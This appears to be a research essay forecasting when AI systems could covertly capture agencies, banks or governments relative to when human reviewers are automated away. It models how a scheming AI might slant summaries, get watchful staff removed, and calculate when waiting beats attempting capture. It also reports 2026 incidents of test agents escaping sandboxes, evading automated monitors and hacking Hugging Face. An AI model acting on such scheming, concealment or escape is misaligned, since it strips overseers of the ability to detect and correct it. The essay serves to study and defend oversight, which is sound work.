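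Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By November it had reached roughly 40. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to discount the dates in the late 2040s. But Todd scored predictions about things like benchmark results and company revenue, and someone can be right about those and still be wrong about agencies and governments.

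None of these forecasts is about covert capture. An AI that does research works for a company that wants it to succeed and gives it what it needs, while an AI capturing an agency has to avoid detection. The forecasts also leave out how much access an AI would have, which differs between institutions. And people must be able to check the outcome of a forecasting question, which they could not do if covert capture succeeded.

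### How much ability capture would take

An AI system could probably capture a weak institution without expert-level ability. Suppose a small licensing board has two officials who work entirely from AI summaries, and nobody handles the original documents. A system there would not need a brilliant strategy, because nobody would question its work. Australia's welfare-debt software was simple, and it kept doing harm without planning or concealing anything. The dates forecast above are therefore probably too late for the small board.

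A state with rival branches is a much harder target. In South Korea, parliament and the Constitutional Court both acted against President Yoon. An AI system that controlled one ministry would still face judges, opposition politicians and journalists who had other sources of information and reasons to look for wrongdoing. Even if it outperformed top experts at every task, it wouldn't automatically have access to these people. It might need years of further deployment, or might never succeed.

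The number of branches matters less if they all rely on the same model. A court that uses it to summarise evidence and a newspaper that uses it to search documents could share the ministry's blind spot. Copies of a model may not pursue the same hidden aim, but if they did, rival branches would protect a government much less than they seem to. An estimated date for a government should therefore take into account how many different models its institutions use.

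### A range for the capability date

The ranges below are judgements, and each has perhaps a one-in-four chance of missing the true date. They assume that AI companies don't deliberately slow down for long, and that the institution already lets AI prepare its files or sort its cases. Until an institution does this, AI could covertly capture it only by breaking into its systems.

| Institution | Capability date | Reasons |
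|---|---|---|
| Small board that relies on AI summaries | 2027 to 2031 | Persuasion is hardly needed; planning for a few weeks may be enough; concealment only has to work on people who rarely check |
| Large bank or national agency with auditors and an outside watchdog | 2028 to 2036 | Planning over six months arrives between 2028 and 2032 on the calculations above; judgement and concealment may take longer |
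| National government with independent courts, parliament and press | 2031 to 2050, perhaps never | It needs access to several institutions at once, and some of them are looking for wrongdoing |

For the large bank or agency, the early end of the range follows METR's trend, and the late end reflects Naam's comparison and the poor results on judgement. The AI Futures Project's forecast supports the early end. If that forecast is right, planning will stop being the obstacle by about 2028, and when AI could capture the institution will depend on its access and on how carefully people check what it does.

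Better results on judgement would do most to bring these dates forward, especially if OpenAI's and Google's internal figures also started to catch up with METR's. The dates should also move earlier if an official evaluator found that a current model had misled competent staff over several months. If horizons on real work were still far below METR's at the end of 2027, the early dates for banks and agencies would look wrong. Testing whether experienced officials notice slanted summaries in their ordinary work would be more informative than another study of political opinions. If they noticed within weeks, the range for a large agency should move several years later. If they didn't, the small board's range would be the better guide even for agencies with hundreds of staff.

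## Working out which comes first, and by how long

On the estimates so far, the bank's investigators will stop opening records between 2029 and 2034, and AI will become able to capture the bank between 2028 and 2036. These ranges overlap too much to show which will happen first, so a forecaster has to work out how likely each order is and how long any window between the two events would last.

Let C be the capability date, H the exit date and W the window:

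W = H − C

A negative W means that the people left first and there is no window.

### Why the two dates move together

C and H partly depend on the same AI skills, so they should not be estimated separately and then subtracted. A model that can read a café's payments, notice that every deposit falls just below a limit and explain why that matters can do much of an analyst's job. It can also use those skills to write a convincing but false explanation. Faster progress in AI therefore tends to bring both dates forward.

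The exit date is roughly the date when AI becomes able to do the job (J) plus the adoption lag (L). Putting J + L in place of H gives:

W = L − (C − J)

So the window is the adoption lag minus the time AI needs to get from doing the job to capturing the institution. Suppose AI can do the job in 2027 and capture the institution in 2030. An institution with a two-year lag replaces its staff in 2029, a year before AI can capture it, so there is no window. An institution with a five-year lag keeps its staff until 2032, so the window is two years. If both abilities arrived a decade later and the lags stayed the same, neither result would change. Studying how institutions adopt AI may therefore reveal more about whether there will be a window than following arguments about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

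### A worked example

The inputs are invented. C averages 2029 with a standard deviation of 3 years, and H averages 2032 with a standard deviation of 4 years. Both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about two thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the average. The correlation between C and H, *r*, is 0.5.

1. The average window is 2032 − 2029 = 3 years.
2. The standard deviation of the window is √(3² + 4² − 2 × r × 3 × 4). With r at 0.5 that is √13, or about 3.6 years.
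3. Capability comes first if W is above zero. Zero is 3 ÷ 3.6 = 0.83 standard deviations below the average.
4. A spreadsheet's normal distribution function shows that about 80 percent of a bell curve lies above that point, so the chance that capability comes first is about 80 percent.

The window has about a 61 percent chance of lasting at least two years, because that threshold is one year, or 0.28 standard deviations, below the average.

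| Correlation | Standard deviation of W | Capability first, if H averages 2032 | Window of at least two years, if H averages 2032 | Capability first, if H averages 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 years | 73% | 58% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 years | 80% | 61% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 years | 95% | 71% | 29% |

Correlation measures how strongly the dates tend to be early or late together. A higher correlation makes the gap between them more predictable but doesn't change its average, which is three years whenever H averages 2032. Suppose the capability date turns out to be 2033, four years later than expected. With no correlation, H still averages 2032, so the people have probably gone. At a correlation of 0.9, H would average nearly 2037, so there would probably still be a window. Higher correlation therefore makes the more likely order even more likely, which is why the last column falls as correlation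 rises.

A correlation of 0.5 between C and H is plausible if AI's ability to do the jobs is closely linked to its ability to capture institutions, but the adoption lag has little to do with either. For example, if J has a standard deviation of 2.5 years and a correlation of 0.8 with C, H has a standard deviation of 4 years, and the lag is independent of both J and C, then the correlation between C and H is 0.8 × 2.5 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The correlation would be lower if H depended more on budgets and regulators.

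The average dates matter more than the correlation. Moving H from 2032 to 2028 cuts the chance that capability comes first from 80 to 39 percent, and four years is well within the errors forecasters make. Three members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025). A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of something very similar before 2028. A standard deviation of three years for C looks modest compared with the differences between these forecasts.

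Bell curves also can't represent "never", which is a real possibility for some jobs. A forecaster can give "never" its own probability and apply the calculation to the remaining probability.

### Whether slow adoption will keep people in place

Capability is very likely to come first if the adoption lag is long. The fullest argument for a long lag is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting people to adopt those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They expect transformative effects to take decades.

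Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on high-stakes work appears at length in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which disputes it. The two had compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They say a major reason is safety, because complicated models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, often enforces this caution. If compliance work followed the same pattern, people would still be reading the files long after AI could.

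The AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from the most cautious users, and that the boldest will set the pace of adoption. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool and train its staff, but a doctor can simply open a chatbot. One study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) answers that such figures often combine very different uses. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

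Both sides have a point, but about different things. An analyst who pastes customer records into a chatbot and copies out its answer has adopted AI without the bank's permission. She still has access to the original records, so the exit date hasn't arrived, but she may have stopped examining them, which would shorten the effective window. Removing her from the process requires a decision by the bank, and the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply to that decision.

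*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that institutions may adopt AI slowly, but argues that this would be a fact about institutions rather than about AI. That is a reasonable objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't weaken the case for a long lag, because the exit date depends on institutions. The paper's objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparisons is more relevant. They compare AI with electricity and the personal computer, while the paper argues that search engines and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades, are closer comparisons.

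Recent figures are consistent with AI adoption being slow on average but fast among a minority of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Among very large firms in finance, professional services and information, the share was 50 to 60 percent. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer. AI use is more common among individuals. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 percent of people used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users did so every day.

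In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. A lag of decades still seems much too long for a bank's first-level analysts, because banking is one of the fastest sectors to adopt AI and a general-purpose model doesn't need years of custom development as the sepsis tool did. A lag of decades is believable for a job that the law assigns to a named person.

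Slow adoption also delays C, because a system that an agency hasn't bought can't steer its decisions. This weakens the case for capability first. Unless AI breaks in from outside, the window can't be longer than the time between when AI starts preparing the files and when people stop reading them. If an agency hesitates for ten years and then replaces its staff within six months, its window is six months at most. Caution therefore helps only if the agency is slow to remove people once AI is in use.

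Kapoor and Narayanan made a related distinction in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026. They wrote that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. They were discussing people who misuse AI, for example in cyberattacks. Such an attack could get an AI system into an agency before the agency would have adopted one. The system would still need officials to keep relying on what it wrote, which again depends on how the agency works.

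### How the people could go first

People leave before AI can capture the institution if the adoption lag is shorter than C − J, the time between AI being able to do the job and being able to capture the institution. There is good reason to expect this gap to be several years in a large institution, because deciding on an alert takes half an hour, while capturing the bank could take months of adapting to people who are trying to catch mistakes.

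Training material is also easier to find for compliance work than for covert capture. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) points out that a company can pay people to record themselves doing almost any work and train a model on the recordings. Banks already have years of alerts, each with an analyst's decision attached. Nobody has a collection of successful covert captures, although histories of fraud and court intrigue might teach a model something. The difference between the two tasks is much smaller at a board whose two officials never see an original document, because misleading them may be barely harder than doing their work.

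Cost pressure shortens the lag, and it is strongest for large groups of junior staff. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports signs that AI is disproportionately affecting the employment of the youngest workers in exposed occupations, which is a bad sign for entry-level checking jobs. But an effect on overall employment is hard to find. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI productivity and uptake in firms* (2026) summarises a study by Audoly, Guerin and Topa at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found little evidence that job advertisements had fallen in AI-exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release. Both findings could be true if employers still want experienced people but are hiring fewer beginners.

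Narayanan and Kapoor predict that cost pressure will eventually lead businesses to devote a growing share of human work to controlling AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, agrees that this could happen but treats it as a choice that people will be tempted to reverse as AI becomes more capable. Market pressure is also a poor safeguard against covert capture. It gives businesses a reason to fix errors that lose them money, such as turning away a good customer, but a system that quietly protected 30 bad customers might save the bank money for years.

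Staff cuts can bring the exit date forward without any help from AI. The lag can then be negative. If an agency dismisses its last file reader in 2028 and AI can't do her work until 2030, L is minus two years. The IRS lost a third of its main enforcement staff while most of its AI was still in development. Where cuts like this drive H, its correlation with C, one of the few things that made the window predictable, drops towards zero, because the election results that lead to such cuts have little to do with how well a model plans.

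### A sudden rush to adopt

The two dates could also fall close together. In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project say that industries will hand over tasks gradually as they become convinced that AI is reliable, but they limit this claim to the period before AI can do virtually everything that top humans can. They agree that if such AI were in use within the next decade, its effects would not be normal at all. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

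If Lifland and colleagues' forecast is right, that could happen very soon. AI would then become able to do the analysts' work and to capture the bank at around the same time, and the window would be little more than the adoption lag. Competition could make the lag short. *Lab vs. Life* notes that bold early adopters may outcompete firms that follow the rules more carefully. If one bank starts clearing its alerts overnight at a tenth of the cost and its regulator doesn't object, directors at every other bank will question whether they still need a hundred analysts.

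The bell curves in the worked example leave out the possibility of a rush, in which people leave within a year of the capability date. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a rush and a 70 percent chance that the example applies as before, with a correlation of 0.5. The chance that capability comes first rises from 80 to 86 percent (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100), but the chance of a window of at least two years falls from 61 to 43 percent (0.7 × 61). A forecaster who reports only which date comes first would therefore make a rush seem beneficial.

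It is very uncertain how likely a rush is. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, argues that society has more inertia now than it did in earlier technological revolutions. This is more plausible for a tax agency than for a bank with shareholders.

### When the AI system recommends the cuts

A capable AI system might be able to get people removed rather than wait for them to leave. Suppose the director of the licensing agency asks it where to save money. It replies that the clerk who files the originals has raised three concerns in five years, and that two of them turned out to be her own mistakes. It suggests scanning each report on arrival and eliminating her job. The figures are correct, and the director has no reason to suspect that the system gains anything from the clerk's departure.

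If D is the time a capable system needs to get the people removed, the exit date becomes the earlier of the ordinary exit date and C + D. In the worked example, capability still comes first 80 percent of the time, because the system can't get anyone removed until it is capable, but no window is now longer than D. If removing the clerk takes one budget cycle, no window lasts two years, however slowly the agency otherwise adopts AI.

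The evidence that AI would do this is thin. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to be able to use superintelligent AI to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape, and sees a possible feedback loop in government when officials use AI to help them regulate. That is a forecast about AI working for its developers. An AI system would also have to be inclined, not just able, to get the clerk removed. But an honest system might write the same memo because scanning is cheaper, and it could do so years before any system is capable of capture. The exit date would then come earlier without any scheme, so a recommendation to automate is barely a warning sign.

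### Different answers for different jobs

Each detector job in an institution also has its own exit date, so a single value of W can be misleading. The table shows the same calculation for the example bank, assuming that each range given earlier has a three-in-four chance of containing the true date, that the average is the middle of the range, and that the correlation is 0.5.

| Job at the bank | Exit date | Chance that AI could capture the bank before people leave the job |
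|---|---|---|
| Analyst, low-risk alerts | End of 2027 to mid-2029 | About 15% |
| Analyst, all other alerts | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 | About 25% |
| Investigator | 2029 to 2034 | About 45% |
| Internal auditor | 2030 to 2036 | About 60% |
| Reporting officer | 2032 at the earliest, perhaps never | Higher still |

Some compliance staff will probably still work at the bank when AI becomes able to capture it covertly, but the analysts, who see nearly everything, are likely to be gone. The auditors see only 200 alerts a month, and the reporting officer rarely sees an original. Each departure may also bring the capability date forward, because a system has fewer people left to deceive. The table leaves this out, so it probably understates the chance that some people will still be there, though by then they would be easier to deceive.

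The correlation should be lower for a shrinking tax agency, because so much depends on budgets and elections. With a correlation of 0.2, there is about a 40 percent chance that the capability date arrives while people still do the IRS's postal audits, and about an 80 percent chance that it arrives while they still do field audits. But the field figure includes auditors who examine only the largest corporations. For the builder with the cash jobs, whom the agency might stop auditing in about 2030, the chance is nearer 30 percent.

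The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of government to AI agents within two years. In August its officials began a further strand of the plan, covering policy and government performance, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). An official summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables". By late November the government had 17 AI partners (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*), and nine technology companies were helping to train its staff (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). If those staff stay, a service could meet the target and still have a person reading the applications.

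If a permit office lost its readers on schedule, in the spring of 2028, H would be known and the result would depend only on C. Using the range for a large agency, the chance that AI could capture the office by then is about 15 percent. If the readers left three years late, the chance would be about 40 percent. Agents that decide alone don't have to persuade anyone, which could bring C forward and raise both chances. But an office that goes straight from paper files to an agent that decides alone gives AI access on the day its readers leave, so it has no window in either case.

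## If AI is capable first: whether people in the jobs would see and act on warnings

On the estimates so far, there is about a 60 percent chance that the example bank will still have internal auditors when AI becomes able to capture it. For them to be of any use, an AI system has to try something while they are there, and then three more things have to go right:

chance of stopping an attempt = chance it leaves a warning sign × chance somebody notices and reports the sign × chance somebody with power acts on the report

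If each of these were 70 percent, given that the earlier ones had gone right, people would stop about a third of attempts.

### Signs that a clerk, an auditor or an inspector could see

An attempt would probably look like an ordinary error to someone in a detector job. The examples in the table are invented, and in most real cases the innocent explanation would be right.

| Person | What he or she sees | Innocent explanation | How to check |
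|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing clerk | Summaries omit failed tests at plants with the same two owners | Those owners use an inspection form that the system reads badly | See whether other plants that use the form lose tests too |
| Bank auditor | Several wrongly closed alerts involve customers with the same accountant | The accountant specialises in cafés and launderettes, whose cash deposits are hard to judge | Look at closed alerts for similar businesses with other accountants |
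| Plant inspector | The schedule hasn't sent anyone to one plant for four years, although neighbours complain about the smell | The plant has a good record and the agency is short of inspectors | See how often plants with similar records get a visit |
| Complaints clerk | The system closes complaints about one plant as duplicates | A campaign group sent in many copies of one letter | Read 20 of the closed complaints |

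Suppose the two owners have a tenth of all the plants, and the licensing clerk finds four omissions, all at theirs. If omissions fell at random, that would happen about once in 10,000 times. Suppose also that she put the chance of a scheme at 1 in 1,000 before looking. If a scheme and random error were the only possibilities, the chance of a scheme would now be about 91 percent. But if there was also a 1 in 100 chance that the system can't read the owners' form, which would produce the same four omissions, the chance of a scheme is only about 9 percent. A fifth omission at the same owners' plants would hardly change that, because both explanations predict it. She would learn much more by checking a different owner's plant that uses the same form.

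Errors that change in response to people would be a stronger sign. If the clerk asks about a missing test, and omissions then stop in her files but continue in everyone else's, a misread form no longer explains them well. This wouldn't be proof either, because the vendor might have fixed the fault for only one type of file. She would also have to compare files with a colleague to notice the difference, and people rarely do that without a reason.

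### Whether an AI system would wait until it could win

A window could also pass without any attempt. The argument for expecting this is that an AI system that wants control may become able to deceive people, and to judge whether an attempt would succeed, before it can capture an institution. If so, it will behave well until it expects to win, and its first serious attempt will probably succeed. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Forum debates compare the situation to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them, so the captain may have no earlier, failed mutiny to learn from.

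Hubinger's 2020 Alignment Forum post, *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, adds a reason to expect few early blunders. He thinks training an advanced model will cost far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of the first one or build theirs in nearly the same way. If the first model is deceptive and its developers miss this during training, the copies will probably be deceptive too. They could coordinate easily and all act at the same time.

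The main reply is that waiting is risky for the AI system. Developers retrain models and replace them, often within months, and a successor may not want the same things. The agency might change supplier, or somebody might discover what the system is planning. Let q0 be its chance of success if it tries now, q1 its chance if it tries later, and d the chance that someone replaces or discovers it in the meantime. If it cares only about succeeding and gets one attempt, waiting pays when:

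(1 − d) × q1 > q0

Suppose q0 is 0.2 and q1 is 0.5. If d is 0.4, waiting gives the system a 0.3 chance of success, which is better than the 0.2 from trying now, so it waits. If d is 0.7, waiting gives it only 0.15, so it does better to try now, even though it will probably fail. The two options are equal when d is 0.6. If the risk is 0.4 every year and reaching q1 takes two years instead of one, the system has only a 0.36 chance of lasting that long. Waiting then gives it a 0.18 chance of success, which is slightly worse than trying now.

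Waiting can be more attractive than these figures suggest, because a system loses little by being replaced if its successor will have the same aim. Suppose all of the 0.7 is the risk of replacement, and half of the possible successors would carry on the scheme. The risk of being replaced by a successor that would drop the scheme is then 0.35, and waiting is again the better choice. Hubinger's argument matters most here, because near-copies would be likely to share an aim.

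The other is the institution's own plans. A bank that announces when its analysts will leave also tells the AI system when the system's chances will improve. If q1 rises to 0.8 once they have gone, waiting is the better choice even when d is 0.7, since 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24. A patient system would wait until the analysts had left before acting, so a few years without incident while they were in place would be poor evidence that the bank no longer needs them.

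The inequality also assumes that the system can accurately estimate its chances of success. Suppose ten separately built systems each estimate the year in which they could succeed, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The earliest estimate will typically be about three years too early, and the system that makes it may well try and fail while people are still watching. If the ten are copies of one model, they will probably make similar errors, and there may be no such early failure. It is uncertain how similar the copies would be, because organisations adapt the same model to different work using different data.

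An AI system with a small aim has less reason to wait than one trying to capture an institution. Most people who deceive their employers want some money or less work rather than control of the company, and some of them get caught. AI systems that cheat in small ways should also get caught occasionally. A window is therefore more likely to contain clumsy or minor misconduct than a capture attempt by a patient system. Whether the minor cases help depends on how people respond to them.

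### Whether anyone would heed the warnings

The AI safety literature calls an early, survivable failure that reveals a danger a *warning shot*. *Will there be warning shots?* doubts that such events will do much good. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book that argues for halting the most advanced AI development. According to the page, people around 2010 used to say the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025, when the page was written, models had done both in tests, and it describes the response as a collective shrug. It argues that each incident happened in the least worrying way possible, because the model did it only some of the time, in a contrived experiment, and was perhaps role-playing. The page expects people to treat it as old news when a later model tries a little harder.

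They also think AI companies are badly placed to learn from failures. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to trace the probable causes and build a safer spacecraft. A company whose model misbehaves can't trace the cause in the same way, so it retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Their other comparison is with COVID, after which most of the riskiest research on viruses continued, although even the possibility that a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic might have been expected to end it.

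Events at OpenAI in 2026 are a fairly good test of this pessimism. In July, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff investigated the alert, found that agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know about the break-in while it was happening.

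The agents left signs, and people noticed them weeks in advance. But the company failed to act on the report, even though its staff know far more about AI than a licensing clerk's supervisor does. One possible reason is that such incidents had become familiar, so another small escape didn't look like a reason to stop work. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and that it always tried to patch the holes.

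The decision in June may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts came to nothing. The account of what happened in May and June also comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July.

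That analysis contains one encouraging finding for people in detector jobs. The agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A person who happened to look might have seen things that the automated checks missed. The agents may also have had little need to hide from people because few were looking. The employee told Booth that OpenAI carefully monitors agents on its internal coding platform but doesn't by default monitor models being tested. Anthropic learned of a similar incident by luck, when one of its researchers, eating lunch in a park, received an email from a model that shouldn't have been able to send it.

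After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed a model, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. So people sometimes respond to a warning once it has an identifiable victim. But the law had not required OpenAI to disclose anything. Booth explains that the new California and New York laws cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. An AI system that quietly slanted decisions on chemical-plant licences might never reach that threshold in any single case.

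The models in this incident broke in to get information that would raise their test scores, not to gain lasting control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The incident is evidence that clumsy misconduct comes early and leaves traces, but it is almost no evidence about how a more patient system would behave.

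Covert capture would also be harder to blame on AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that if AI helped cause a pandemic, people might never establish that it had, just as they still dispute the origin of COVID. Hugging Face at least knew it had been attacked, and reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. A family living beside an unsafe plant wouldn't know that anything had happened. If the plant later exploded, investigators might well blame the owners and the inspector, and never examine a summary written three years earlier.

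Acting on a report can also make matters worse. Suppose the clerk's supervisor believes her and complains to the vendor, which retrains the model on her examples until the omissions stop. The model may now summarise honestly, or it may have learned to mention every failed test but describe the failures as minor. Her next few checks will find no omissions in either case, and the agency will trust the system more than it did before her report.

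### How much the number of people matters

Suppose each analyst at the bank has a 2 percent chance per year of noticing an attempt and reporting it, and that one analyst's chance doesn't depend on another's. The 2 percent is invented, since the fraud studies don't provide a rate per person. With *n* analysts who each have a chance *p*, the chance of at least one report is:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

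This gives 87 percent for 100 analysts and 18 percent for 10. A large staff of unremarkable people can therefore be good at detection, and a bank that cuts the team by 90 percent loses most of that protection, even if it keeps average performers and the work still gets done. Warnings from a larger staff are also more likely to be heeded, because 100 analysts would produce two reports a year on average, and a second report makes the first harder to dismiss as one person's mistake.

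All of this depends on the analysts looking at different evidence, or at least looking at it separately. Suppose they stop opening records and instead read summaries by the same AI system that is making the attempt. In nine attempts out of ten, the summaries contain no sign of the attempt, so no analyst can notice it. In the tenth, the system makes a mistake that each analyst has a 20 percent chance of seeing. Each analyst's overall chance of noticing an attempt is still 2 percent.

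| | 10 analysts | 100 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Each reads the original records | 18% | 87% |
| All read the same AI summaries | 9% | 10% |

When analysts share summaries, going from 10 analysts to 100 raises the chance that someone notices and reports a problem by about one percentage point. A single clerk who still read the originals and had a 15 percent chance of noticing and reporting the problem would be more likely to catch it than all 100 analysts together.

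Analysts can also fail together for reasons other than summaries. They might all have learned the work from the same manual, or all report to a manager who dislikes being bothered. Keeping the original records open to everyone wouldn't help much if the problem is the manager.

### People who are present but no longer looking

Even people who have access to the originals may stop consulting them. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept what a machine recommends and stop looking for evidence against it.

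In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some insist that officials may overrule the software, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green compared these policies with research on how people use such software and concluded that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them. They struggle to judge the quality of recommendations, and often overrule correct recommendations and follow incorrect ones. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a nominal human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and gives it somebody to blame. His review came out before language models were in wide use, and much of the research behind it concerned numerical risk scores. A written summary with reasons gives a reader more to check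 than a score does, but it can also be more convincing.

Experiments with language models also suggest that people miss errors in automated advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model that they were free to ignore. Half of the doctors received sound advice on every case, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors given the errors scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the others, even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial was small, and no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from believing bad advice. Still, doctors diagnosing a patient have stronger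 reasons to be careful than officials renewing dozens of licences a day, so officials may miss more errors.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran a much larger experiment for *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct wrong suggestions engaged less with the task and accepted more errors than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. These were survey participants doing an unfamiliar task for a short time, and professionals might behave differently. But many offices also make it more work to disagree than to agree. An official can accept the summary with one click, but has to find the report, write a memo and explain the delay to challenge it.

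The licensing clerk, who only had to file the originals, is in a better position than most of the people in these studies, because automation bias mainly affects people whose task is to approve a machine's output. A job that involves handling evidence for some other reason may therefore remain useful for longer than a formal reviewer's job.

People can also lose the skill of noticing warning signs. The best-known recent evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths that could turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after.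 The researchers think doctors who got used to the AI's prompts became less attentive without them.

A fall of six percentage points within months, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, would be alarming if AI caused all of it, but the study can't establish that because it wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. The patients or the workload may have differed between the two periods. Nor did the study test whether the doctors' skills would recover after some time without AI. Compliance skills may also fade more slowly, because spotting a suspicious pattern of deposits depends more on knowledge and less on perception than spotting a growth on a moving image. Still, the study is a reason to doubt plans that keep a few analysts as a fallback but have them spend most days approving an agent's conclusions.

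Inattention has a large effect on the staffing calculation. Suppose all 100 analysts can still open the original records with one click but do so for only a tenth of their alerts. If an analyst can notice an attempt only in records she opens, her chance of noticing and reporting it falls from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. The chance that anyone on the team reports it falls from 87 percent to 18 percent, the same as for ten analysts who open the records for every alert.

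The effective window can therefore end years before the full window. Suppose AI becomes able to capture the bank at the start of 2030 and the last investigator leaves at the end of 2033, so the full window lasts four years. In 2031 the bank starts giving investigators case files written by AI, with links to the records. The investigators follow the links in nearly every case at first, in half by the end of the year, and hardly ever after the middle of 2032. The effective window is about two and a half years at most, and shorter if the head of compliance stopped answering the investigators' questions about the files in 2031.

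## If the jobs are automated first: what is lost and what could still notice

Suppose the licensing agency stops employing people to handle original reports in 2029, and no AI system is able to capture the agency until 2032. For those three years, the software summarises files with only ordinary mistakes. Then the vendor installs a new model that can plan for months and conceal what it is doing. It immediately takes over everything the old model did, including holding the files, drafting the summaries and deciding which complaints an official sees.

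A system in that position already has much of what covert capture requires. The agency gave its predecessor access, and after three good years, officials are used to approving its work. Nobody still at the agency remembers how often plants used to fail their pressure tests, so a drop in failures wouldn't look odd. The agency probably wouldn't know that the system had become capable of covert capture.

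The summaries from those three years are still useful. A model that couldn't have captured the agency wrote them, so they probably contain no large, long-term scheme. If the agency keeps a copy that later models can't change, an outsider could compare the new model's results with it.

### A government that no longer needs its staff

The argument that rulers depend on other people's cooperation concerns a ruler who wants to do something wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a related argument that doesn't require a plotter, human or AI. Governments respond to citizens partly because voters can remove them, and partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. The paper suggests that this need may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, though it is easy to overlook because no government has ever been without it. If AI does most of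 the work and taxes on its profits supply most government revenue, a government loses much less by neglecting its citizens.

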